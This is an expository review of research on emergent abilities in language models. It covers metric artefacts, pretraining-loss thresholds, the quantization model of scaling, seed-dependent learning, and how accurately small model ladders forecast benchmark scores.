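In their 2023 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many reported emergent abilities come from the choice of metric rather than a sudden change in the models. Another cause they give is a test with too few questions to measure low accuracy. On a test of 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 0.1% has about a 90% chance of scoring zero. More questions, or repeated attempts at each one, would show that its accuracy isn't zero.

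The other cause is a shortage of large models. At the time of the experiments, OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. With an exponent of 0.9, nearly the whole rise in score from 10% to 90% could occur between those two models and look like a single jump.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the argument that sudden jumps can come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy on four- and five-digit answers appeared to jump with scale. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically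 as answers got longer, as p^k predicts if each of k tokens is correct with probability p.

Next they looked at published results from the BIG-Bench collection of language-model tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. For tasks on which Google's LaMDA models seemed to jump in multiple-choice accuracy, switching to the Brier score removed the jump. The 92% figure would be stronger evidence if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, because the most common metrics would account for many of the jumps even if the choice of metric had no effect.

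Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where researchers had not reported emergent abilities. In small networks that compress and then reconstruct images, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. They produced similar jumps in character recognition by giving credit only when a model classified several images in a row correctly.

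The arithmetic test is the most convincing of these because it changes only the scoring. The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that the metric created any particular jump in language models.

A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), questions another part of the BIG-Bench analysis. Schaeffer and colleagues had looked for jumps using an automatic score, which divides the range of results by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. They found possible emergence under at most 5 of 39 metrics. According to the survey, the cutoff was a score of 100. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. To reach 100 with the same range, the median step would have to be below 0.85 percentage points. The count of 5 in 39 is therefore probably too low.

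Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they say their paper does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. They also accept that some jumps could come from real breaks in the scaling law, as Caballero and colleagues propose, while others arise from the metric under a single power law.

### Replies to the metric argument

Jason Wei, first author on the original emergent abilities paper, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric but argues that exact match is often what people want. If someone asks for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but it is still no use, and any rule for partial credit would be arbitrary.

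The reply is that a jump in useful performance matters even when the underlying probabilities changed gradually, which doesn't dispute the mechanism. Anyone forecasting a capability threshold is concerned with such jumps, and a smooth metric helps them only if they can reliably convert it into the score that matters. When Wei wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence of a reliable way to do this. Wei and colleagues had found that the loss on correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance, but they couldn't predict from this when the scores would rise.

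Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares sudden rises in task scores to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. It argues that many reasoning tasks have a real hurdle, because one wrong step can ruin everything that follows. A chain of 100 independent steps succeeds 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable and 90% of the time if each is 99.9% reliable.

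In four-digit addition, researchers know the steps and can measure each one. For many real tasks, the post says, nobody knows how to divide the work into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it. In those cases, the p^k formula can be used to explain a jump afterward but not to predict it. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised a related objection in Quanta Magazine (2024), pointing out that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when.

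Some jumps remain under smoother metrics. Wei cites a task that involves writing words in the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss on the correct answer has a large kink. He also shows BIG-Bench tasks on which several partial-credit metrics rise sharply at the same scale. In other cases, the score gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply, a pattern that exact-match scoring of a steadily improving model can't produce.

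*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time. It argues that this is evidence of a real change within the model, since the measures share no scoring threshold. However, the models are small, and a shift in vocabulary isn't the same as gaining an ability that a benchmark would test.

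### Loss thresholds

Researchers can also look for jumps by comparing task scores with pretraining loss, which combines the effects of model size and data. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with the same tokenizer and architecture on one mixture of English and Chinese text. Three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested these three on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens and plotted the scores against loss.

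On each benchmark, models of different sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually climbed. These four were the exam collections MMLU (in English) and C-Eval (in Chinese), and the school maths problems in GSM8K, in English and in translation. The 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens each, stayed close to random on all four.

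MMLU and RACE, a reading test, both use multiple-choice questions with worked examples in the prompt, and both are scored by accuracy. Yet RACE scores improved from the start while MMLU scores stayed flat, so the metric alone can't easily explain the difference. Du and colleagues suggest that it arises because MMLU's questions are harder.

Du and colleagues also replaced MMLU and C-Eval accuracy with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained with both. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they say this was not progress on the task. A model that always assigns 25% to each of four options has a Brier score of 0.75 (lower is better), and the models did no better than that until the loss reached the threshold.

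A model can improve its Brier score without gaining any knowledge, by becoming less confident. On four-option questions, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random scores 1.5 on average. Spreading the probability evenly halves that to 0.75, though the model still knows none of the answers. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weaker evidence against a jump than it might appear.

The results don't rule out smooth progress at an earlier step of the calculation. The three MMLU metrics in the comparison don't include the log-probability of the right answer, which tracked compute best in the 2024 study of multiple-choice scoring. That log-probability may have improved steadily while the model's choice among the options stayed random.

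Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. If the loss threshold is η, a forecaster can set L = η in the scaling law and solve for the compute needed to reach it. In the worked example, a loss of 2.2 requires 10^23 FLOP.

The forecaster still has to know η. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be inferred from scores that are still at chance, so at least one model has to cross the threshold first. A small model can do this if it is trained on enough text to reach the same loss. The forecaster can then use η to predict when other models in the same family will cross the threshold, but not to predict a new ability.

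### When equal loss means equal ability

A loss threshold found for one model applies to another only if models with the same loss have the same abilities. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is the exponential of the loss) and rely on it when comparing designs. Under this assumption, a researcher can expect the design with the lower loss to be more capable, even if nobody can predict what it will be able to do.

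Du and colleagues' results support the correspondence between pretraining loss and task performance for one training corpus. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports similar results for recalling sequences from earlier in the input. Larger models acquired the recall abilities after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes mostly acquired each ability at about the same pretraining loss. In one comparison, the smallest model acquired the ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

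Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which changes to training break the link, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models during training). They measured a model's loss on general text and its loss on the right answers to benchmark questions, and fitted

L_task = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

where E_text and E_task are the two floors and K and κ are fitted constants. If L_text − E_text falls as C^(−α), then L_task − E_task falls as C^(−α·κ). When κ is greater than one, the loss on answers falls faster than the loss on text, which is what a sharp exact-match curve requires.

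Changing the model size, context length, learning rate or learning-rate schedule hardly moved the curve. Changing the tokenizer also had little effect, as did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially.

The table shows three Llama models of 417 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu contains educational web pages, C4 contains more general web pages, and the Pile is a mixture of sources, here without its copyrighted text. The first loss column is an average over five text collections, and the others show the loss on the right answers to benchmark questions.

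| Training data | Average text loss | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.46 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.18 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on text, but their losses on MMLU answers differ by more than 3 nats. The FineWeb-Edu model does better on the exam questions in MMLU and ARC-Easy, while the C4 model does slightly better on the everyday situations in HellaSwag and PIQA. The model trained on the Pile has the lowest text loss of the three, yet it does worse than the FineWeb-Edu model on all four benchmarks. A developer who changes the data mixture therefore can't assume that a loss threshold from earlier models still applies.

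Even with fixed data, the correspondence is only approximate. A Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu had the same loss as the Llama model on held-out FineWeb-Edu text (2.90), but its loss on ARC-Easy answers was 5.27, compared with 5.73 for the Llama model. That gap is nearly as large as the one between the Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4. On MMLU, the Mamba and Llama losses were much closer, at 2.14 and 2.24. Individual abilities can also differ between runs that vary only in seed.

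Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy, so their law doesn't account for the wrong options in a multiple-choice test. Their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC Challenge, but the law fit the loss on that benchmark's correct answers as well as it fit the loss on other benchmarks. A forecaster could have extrapolated that loss successfully and still not known when accuracy would start to rise.

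Some training methods may also change the relationship between loss and task accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that sharing one table for input and output tokens is why certain published models fell off the expected curve. They also cite work in which gradually building a deeper model from the layers of a smaller one changed the relationship. Du and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models with equal pretraining loss performed differently after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), so loss predicts performance most reliably for models tested directly after pretraining.

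## Why individual abilities are learned abruptly and at varying scales

Pretraining loss could fall smoothly even if a model learned each skill abruptly, because the loss averages over so many kinds of prediction that the effect of learning any one skill would be too small to notice. Experiments that repeat a training run with different random seeds show that the scale at which a model learns a skill depends partly on chance.

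### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turn the idea of many small steps into a formula. They make three assumptions:

1. Prediction depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it.
2. Some quanta reduce loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. Scaling up adds more quanta from the same list.
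3. The frequency with which quanta help to predict text follows a power law.

Number the skills k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most to the least frequently used. The probability that a random token depends on skill k is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose each token depends on exactly one skill, and its loss is b before the model learns that skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills pays a on the tokens they cover and b on the rest, so its average loss is

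L_n = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is close to the area under k^(−(α+1))/Z from n to infinity, which is n^(−α)/(αZ). Therefore

L_n − a ≈ (b − a)/(αZ) · n^(−α)

This is a single-exponent law with a as its floor. Other assumptions about a and b, such as a higher starting loss for rarer skills, also give exact or approximate power laws.

Michaud and colleagues derive the scaling law for parameters by assuming that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. Then n is proportional to N, and the parameter exponent is α. For data, they assume that a skill has to appear a fixed number of times, τ, in the training data for a model to learn it. The last skill the model can learn from D tokens satisfies D·p_n = τ, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the data exponent is α/(α+1).

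### What the exponent leaves out

The loss formula depends on how many skills a model has learned, not which ones. Suppose three-digit addition is skill number 1,000 and it trades places with skill number 1,000,000. The loss curve would stay exactly the same, so no measurement of α, however precise, could detect the swap, but addition would need 1,000 times as many parameters. With α = 0.34, the parameter exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, it would also need about 10,000 times as much data.

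The step also would not show up in the loss curve when it happened. Learning skill k removes a fraction of about α/k of the remaining excess loss. For skill number 1,000 that is 0.034%, roughly a thirtieth of the 1% scatter between runs in the earlier examples. But a benchmark testing only this skill would go from failure to success at the same moment.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it helps to predict the training text. This would work rather well in their model, because a twofold error in the frequency would cause a twofold error in the estimate of the data required, whereas solving a loss curve for compute raises any proportional error to the power 1/α. But nobody has a reliable list of skills, let alone their frequencies.

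Frequency alone may not determine when a skill is learned, because some skills are harder than others. The version of the model in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives each skill its own number of required examples, T_k, so learning a skill that appears with frequency p_k takes T_k/p_k tokens. A common but difficult skill can therefore need more data than a rare but easy one.

### Evidence for and against the model

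Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on an artificial task with the structure the model assumes. In each input, exactly one of 500 control bits equals 1, and its position determines which three of another 100 bits matter. The network must determine whether the sum of those three bits is odd or even. The 500 subtasks occur with power-law frequencies (α = 0.4). As the networks or datasets grew, average loss fell roughly as a power law, but loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. Loss generally dropped first on the more common subtasks.

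The exponents matched less well. The theory predicted that loss would fall with training steps with an exponent of about 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45 because networks learned the rarer subtasks faster than predicted.

In a similar experiment with 64 subtasks, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) found that the drop in average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for a typical subtask. These experiments show that sharp steps can add up to a smooth curve, but not that natural language has this structure.

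The evidence from language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on individual tokens in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. Loss dropped sharply at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes, which they attribute to most tokens depending on many skills. Their theory doesn't specify the number of skills per token, so it can fit either a sharp curve or a gradual one. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they had only one run per size.

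They also tried to measure the frequencies directly. They grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly each would change the model's parameters in training, and treated each group as a skill. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 implied by Pythia's parameter exponent of 0.083. They estimated the uncertainty in the slope to be at least 0.2. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 corresponds to a parameter exponent α between 0.04 and 0.44. This range includes both Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 and Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34, so the agreement is weak evidence for their explanation.

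The predicted relation between the parameter and data exponents is a sharper test. From the parameter exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues reported, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.253. Their fitted value was 0.285, which Michaud and colleagues note is slightly closer to the model's prediction than to that of a rival theory in which the two exponents are equal. But with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit, the model predicts 0.258 and the fitted value is 0.366. The gap is far larger than the error bars, and equal exponents now fit well.

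*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. In its alternative "Domino" model, the time to learn n skills is proportional to n, which makes the exponents for parameters and steps equal.

Another simplification is that parameters and data limit learning separately. In practice, a developer can make up for less of one with more of the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same picture to motivate a law in which both together determine how many skills a model learns.

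### The order in which models learn

The original model also treats skills as independent, although many build on others. Minniti and colleagues point out that a network would probably learn x^8 more easily after learning to square a number. In their version, the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty given the skills already learned, and inversely proportional to its frequency.

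The order in which a network learns abilities can change with its training data. Minniti and colleagues built pairs of tasks in which a composite task used the answer to a simpler one. When the training data contained nearly equal numbers of examples of each, networks learned the simpler task first. When the composite task was five times as common, most networks learned it first, apparently without going through the simpler one. A developer who changes the data mixture could therefore change the order in which abilities appear, as well as when each one appears.

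Real language models learn tasks in a fairly stable order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained their attention on 91 simple and composite tasks, recording when each of nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters first passed a fixed accuracy on each task during training. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64, even for models from different developers. The models learned copying first and multistep arithmetic late, and they usually learned composite tasks after their components.

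Models varied more in when they learned each ability than in the order they learned them. A forecaster could use the order from earlier models to guess which familiar ability a new model will learn next, but that order doesn't include abilities that no model has yet shown.

### Learning an attention pattern

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates what changes inside a model when an ability appears. A transformer has many attention heads. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and gathers information mainly from those with high weights. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

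They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In their repetition task, the prompt contains a string followed by the same string without its last token, and the model has to supply that token. They counted the ability as learned at the first checkpoint where the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned the task. At smaller sizes, some runs learned it and others never did in 143,000 training steps. Successful runs learned it at different steps depending on the seed, and earlier on average in larger models. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%.

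The result also depends on the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues based their main analysis on single prompts because a model could learn different examples of the same task at different times. When they compared several copying prompts at 410 million parameters, they included only seeds that had solved every prompt, and the comparison lists seven of the ten seeds.

Within a training run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. At the same time, some attention heads went from spreading their weights almost evenly to following clear patterns. One head learned to attend to the previous token, and another learned to find the token to copy. Completing the string requires both heads, which may be why progress was abrupt.

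To test whether these patterns caused the jump, they transplanted them:

1. Run the prompt through the first checkpoint that has the ability, and record every head's attention pattern.
2. Run the same prompt through the checkpoint just before it, replacing one head's pattern with the recorded one, and measure how much the probability of the right token rises.
3. Repeat this for each head, and pick the 16 with the largest effect.
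4. Replace all 16 patterns at once.

The earlier checkpoint then recovered most of the difference in performance, with no further training. The same method worked for three other tasks, including one that requires picking the right name from a sentence about two people. So the patterns were the main thing the earlier checkpoint still lacked. But the two checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart. Transplanting the patterns into a much less trained model might do nothing, because that model may lack other things the task requires.

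Artificial tasks allowed a cleaner test because the right pattern is known in advance. In one, the model predicts rows of cells where each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention weights towards the right cells, learning began almost at once. Without that help, longer rows made the initial plateau longer, although the rule was no harder.

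More heads led to lower final loss, and the researchers suspect that each head searches for the pattern independently. If so, adding heads would gradually raise the odds that a model finds it. For example, if each head had a 2% chance of finding the pattern, at least one would find it 15% of the time with eight heads and 73% of the time with 64. But on another artificial task, adding layers made learning worse.

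### Two groups of runs

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used far more seeds to show how scale affects these odds. They trained small transformers on sums with up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the scores split into one group of runs that handled the longer sums and another of runs that failed.

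As models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both rose gradually over the same range of sizes. The one sudden change in the distribution came at smaller sizes, when successful runs first appeared, at three layers in one series and at two heads per layer in another. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task, though many runs above that minimum still failed.

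All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the two groups. They remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

Repeating the experiment on full language models would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions, with up to 80 random resets per mixture. Random guessing on MMLU would score 25%, and a score near 0% means the model did not answer in the required format.

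| Parameters | Share of MMLU in the mixture | Scores across resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | Over 20% | All around or above 25% |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around or above 25% |

With the 10% mixture, the smaller model's MMLU losses across runs also fell into separate groups, but its training losses formed a single smooth peak. So even a perfect forecast of training loss would not have let a developer predict which runs would learn to answer the questions.

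A larger model can also produce more extreme failures. In a test of English grammar with 80 seeds, three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule.

### How single runs and averages mislead

Published scaling curves usually have one run per model size. Suppose the chance of learning an ability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes, and that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 0%. The chance of learning rises steadily, but with one run per size, there is a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 90%, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. There is also a 41% chance that a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. A researcher who saw a single jump would probably report a critical scale, but repeating the experiment could easily move it.

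Zhao and colleagues found both smooth and abrupt curves on a counting task by following different seeds across model sizes. Using the same seed at every size doesn't remove the effect of chance, because the seed's starting parameters at one size have no meaningful relation to those at another.

In the example, averaging many runs gives 9%, 27%, 45%, 63% and 81%. This correctly suggests gradual change, but no individual model scores near 45%. A developer who used the average to predict a single run would expect a mediocre model, but the run would produce either a good model or a useless one.

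On the counting task, widening the network first lowered the average score across runs and then raised it, even though the successful runs improved throughout. The average fell only because a smaller share of runs succeeded. Some of the U-shaped curves that researchers have reported for large models could have the same cause, but confirming this would take more than one run per size.

### Onset as a probability

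An onset forecast should therefore give the probability, at each scale, that a run with a stated recipe will reach a stated level of performance. For example, it might give a model a 30% chance of passing 80% accuracy at 10^24 FLOP and an 85% chance at 10^25. A single critical scale is a reasonable summary only if the probability climbs from near zero to near one over a narrow range of scales. Relatedly, Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting the likelihood of success and the performance of a successful run separately.

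The forecaster also has to allow for error in the curve. At a scale where half of runs succeed, the measured success rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten seeds and 3.5 with 200. More seeds don't help if every pilot run is below the minimum capacity, because all of them fail. Similarly, runs below a sharp break provide almost no information about it.

A developer planning one training run needs the probability that this run will cross a capability threshold, while a regulator may care about the first model anywhere to cross it. If each run at a given scale has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold and ten developers independently train one model each, there is a 65% chance that at least one will cross it. The first model could therefore cross the threshold well below the scale at which a typical run does. Shared data and methods would make the developers' results less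 independent than this calculation assumes.

### From small models to frontier models

Nobody can afford to train a frontier model from dozens of seeds, so whether these results apply at that scale is a matter of judgement. Baherwani and colleagues' language models all have fewer than a billion parameters, and the abilities they tested are elementary. By 160 million parameters, every run had learned the repetition task. Frontier models are far larger than the models for which learning such skills is uncertain, so the seed should hardly affect whether they learn them. The Qwen2.5 results are similar, but they come from resetting part of a trained model, which may not produce the same variation as training from scratch.

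Harder abilities may also arrive more gradually. Most of the tokens that Michaud and colleagues examined improved at several scales, and Minniti and colleagues say it is unclear whether complex skills are learned in single steps at all. A laboratory that noticed a missing ability could also change its training data. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, including more exam questions in the mixture made unreliable learning reliable without a larger model.

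The abilities that matter for a capability threshold are by definition ones that current models only just have or lack, and small models varied most on abilities at the edge of what they could do. An ability that needs many skills at once could be more uncertain than any of them. For example, if a model has a 95% chance of having each of ten independent skills, it has only about a 60% chance of having all ten. The order in which models learn abilities stayed fairly consistent up to 13 billion parameters, which suggests that larger models don't learn in a wholly different way.

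Chance probably still affects when frontier models gain their newest abilities, but we can't determine how much from small models. A forecaster with one run at each large scale should treat a sudden jump as one draw from a distribution of unknown width, and predict a wider range for the next onset than the jump suggests.

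## How accurately small runs have predicted task scores

Researchers test forecasts of task scores the same way they test forecasts of loss, by comparing them with results from larger models left out of the fit. Forecasts of the average score across many tasks have usually been within a few percentage points of the actual score. Forecasts for single tasks have ranged from nearly exact to useless, and it is hard to tell beforehand how accurate the forecast for a given task will be.

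### Averages and single tasks

David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) found that combined scores were easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. He used results from eleven model architectures spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. When he extrapolated across one order of magnitude, his predictions of the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, were off by an average of 6 percentage points. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, the average error was 18 points, though the predictions were still better than chance.

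If the errors on 23 tasks were independent and equally large, averaging would divide them by √23, or about 4.8. Owen's error for the average is only three times smaller than his error for single tasks. The comparison is rough, because his single tasks came from the wider BIG-Bench collection, but it suggests that tasks share some of their error. For example, a model with unusually good training data would score above its forecast on many tasks at once.

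Owen's models came from many developers. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, removed that source of variation by training 104 models of their own, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. They first predicted each model's loss from its compute and its ratio of tokens to parameters. They then converted loss L into an average error rate, the share of wrong answers, with the formula

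Err = ε − k·exp(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. The error rate falls faster as loss gets lower, which partly offsets the diminishing returns in loss itself.

The main target was a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. Training it took about 20 times as much compute as all the fitted runs combined. The table gives the difference between the predicted and true error rates as a percentage of the true rate. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, and OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions.

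| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

An 80% miss is very large. If the model really got 30% of the questions wrong, the forecast would have been 54% or 6%.

The most accurate predictions of the 17-task average were probably partly luck. If the task errors were independent and equal in size, averaging would shrink them about fourfold. The four single-task errors on RedPajama average 13%, so the expected miss for the 17-task average is about 3%, compared with the 0.05% observed. The RefinedWeb result is close to 3%, as is the 3.6% miss on another target, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens.

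Forecasts of the average score stayed accurate even without filtering the tasks. Gadre and colleagues first kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored 10 points above chance. When they averaged all 46 instead, the error stayed below 3%. But a task is easy to forecast for as long as it stays at chance, so including it can make the average more predictable without making it more informative. If one of the 46 tasks jumped from 25% to 75%, the average would rise by only 1.1 points, so a developer could forecast the average almost perfectly and still miss the jump.

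Converting loss to error rate required data from larger models than forecasting loss did. Gadre and colleagues fitted the loss law to models of up to 411 million parameters and predicted the 6.9-billion-parameter model's loss to within 0.7%. To fit the curve that converts loss to error rate, they added a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Without it, the prediction error on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The loss forecast was the same in both cases, so all of the extra error came from extrapolating the conversion curve too far.

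### The two-step method

A forecaster who wants the score on one task can replace loss on general text with loss on that task's correct answers. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested this on OLMo 2, a family of open models. Their targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The method works as follows:

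1. Train a "ladder" of small models with the same architecture and data mixture as the target. Theirs had 16, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and cost less than 1% of the two targets' combined compute.
2. Measure each model's task loss, which is its loss on the text of the correct answer, in bits per byte. Fit the standard law in parameters and tokens, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to it.
3. Fit an S-curve from task loss L to accuracy, Acc = b + a/(1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))).
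4. Predict the target's task loss with the first curve, and put the result into the second.

The S-curve is fitted to more data than the loss law because every checkpoint saved during training supplies a point. Bhagia and colleagues used about 1,400 checkpoints. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to keep the fit sensible on tasks where the ladder models did poorly.

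The table shows how each step performed for the 7-billion-parameter model. The middle column shows how the S-curve alone performed when given the model's true task loss. Social IQa contains questions about social situations.

| Task | Error in task loss | Error in accuracy from true loss | Error in accuracy from both steps | Same, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.6 |
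| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 3.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 5.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 8.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 10.4 |

To a first approximation, the final error is

S·δ + e

where δ is the error in predicted task loss, S is the slope of the S-curve at that point, and e is the S-curve's own error. On ARC Challenge, the ladder overestimated task loss by about 0.05 bits per byte. The published constants give a slope of about −1.15 points of accuracy for each 0.01 bits per byte, so this lowered the forecast by nearly 6 points. The S-curve was itself almost 5 points too low, and the two errors added up to 10.4.

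On Social IQa the two errors nearly cancelled. The predicted loss was too high, which lowered the forecast by about 4 points, but the S-curve was about 3 points too high. The accurate final forecast is therefore poor evidence that either step would be accurate on the next model. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the forecast is √(S²σ_L² + σ_A²), where S is the slope of the S-curve, σ_L is the typical error in task loss and σ_A is the typical error of the S-curve.

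The slope of the S-curve also explains why a bad loss forecast has little effect on predicted accuracy for some tasks. CommonsenseQA has a gentle S-curve, so an error of about 0.1 bits per byte in its task loss, twice the error on ARC Challenge, shifted the predicted accuracy by only about 4 points. Any S-curve is steepest halfway between its two limits, so the same error in loss changes predicted accuracy most when a model is partway through learning a task. That is also when someone forecasting a capability threshold most needs an accurate prediction.

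Task loss doesn't account for the wrong options, so Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that compares the right option with the others. This reduced the average error of the S-curve step from 3.6% to 2.75%, but raised the error of the final forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model from 5.2% to 8.4%. The new loss varies so little that a tiny error in the first step becomes a large one in the second. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a loss of 0.69 means random guessing and 0.65 means 83% accuracy.

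Loss on general web text predicted ARC Challenge scores much better than task loss did, with a final error of 1.4% instead of 16.9%, but it was worse for MMLU and HellaSwag. A forecaster can't know which loss will predict better until the target model exists. Bhagia and colleagues suggest checking how much each task's results fluctuate over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten tasks, fluctuation in task loss had a correlation of 0.82 with the S-curve's error. Their published figures give a correlation of only about 0.33 without Winogrande, a noisy pronoun test that they had left out of their main eight tasks, so the check is less useful than the ten-task correlation suggests.

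All these scores come from an easier format, in which the evaluator measures the model's loss on each possible answer separately and takes the answer with the lowest loss. In the usual multiple-choice format, the model sees all the options and gives a letter. The ladder models were too small to beat chance in this format. The 7-billion-parameter model began to improve quickly at about step 70,000 of its training and the 13-billion-parameter model at about step 20,000, each on all tasks at once. Both had used 1.2 or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP by then, about six times the compute of the largest ladder run, but two models are too few to tell whether the match is a coincidence.

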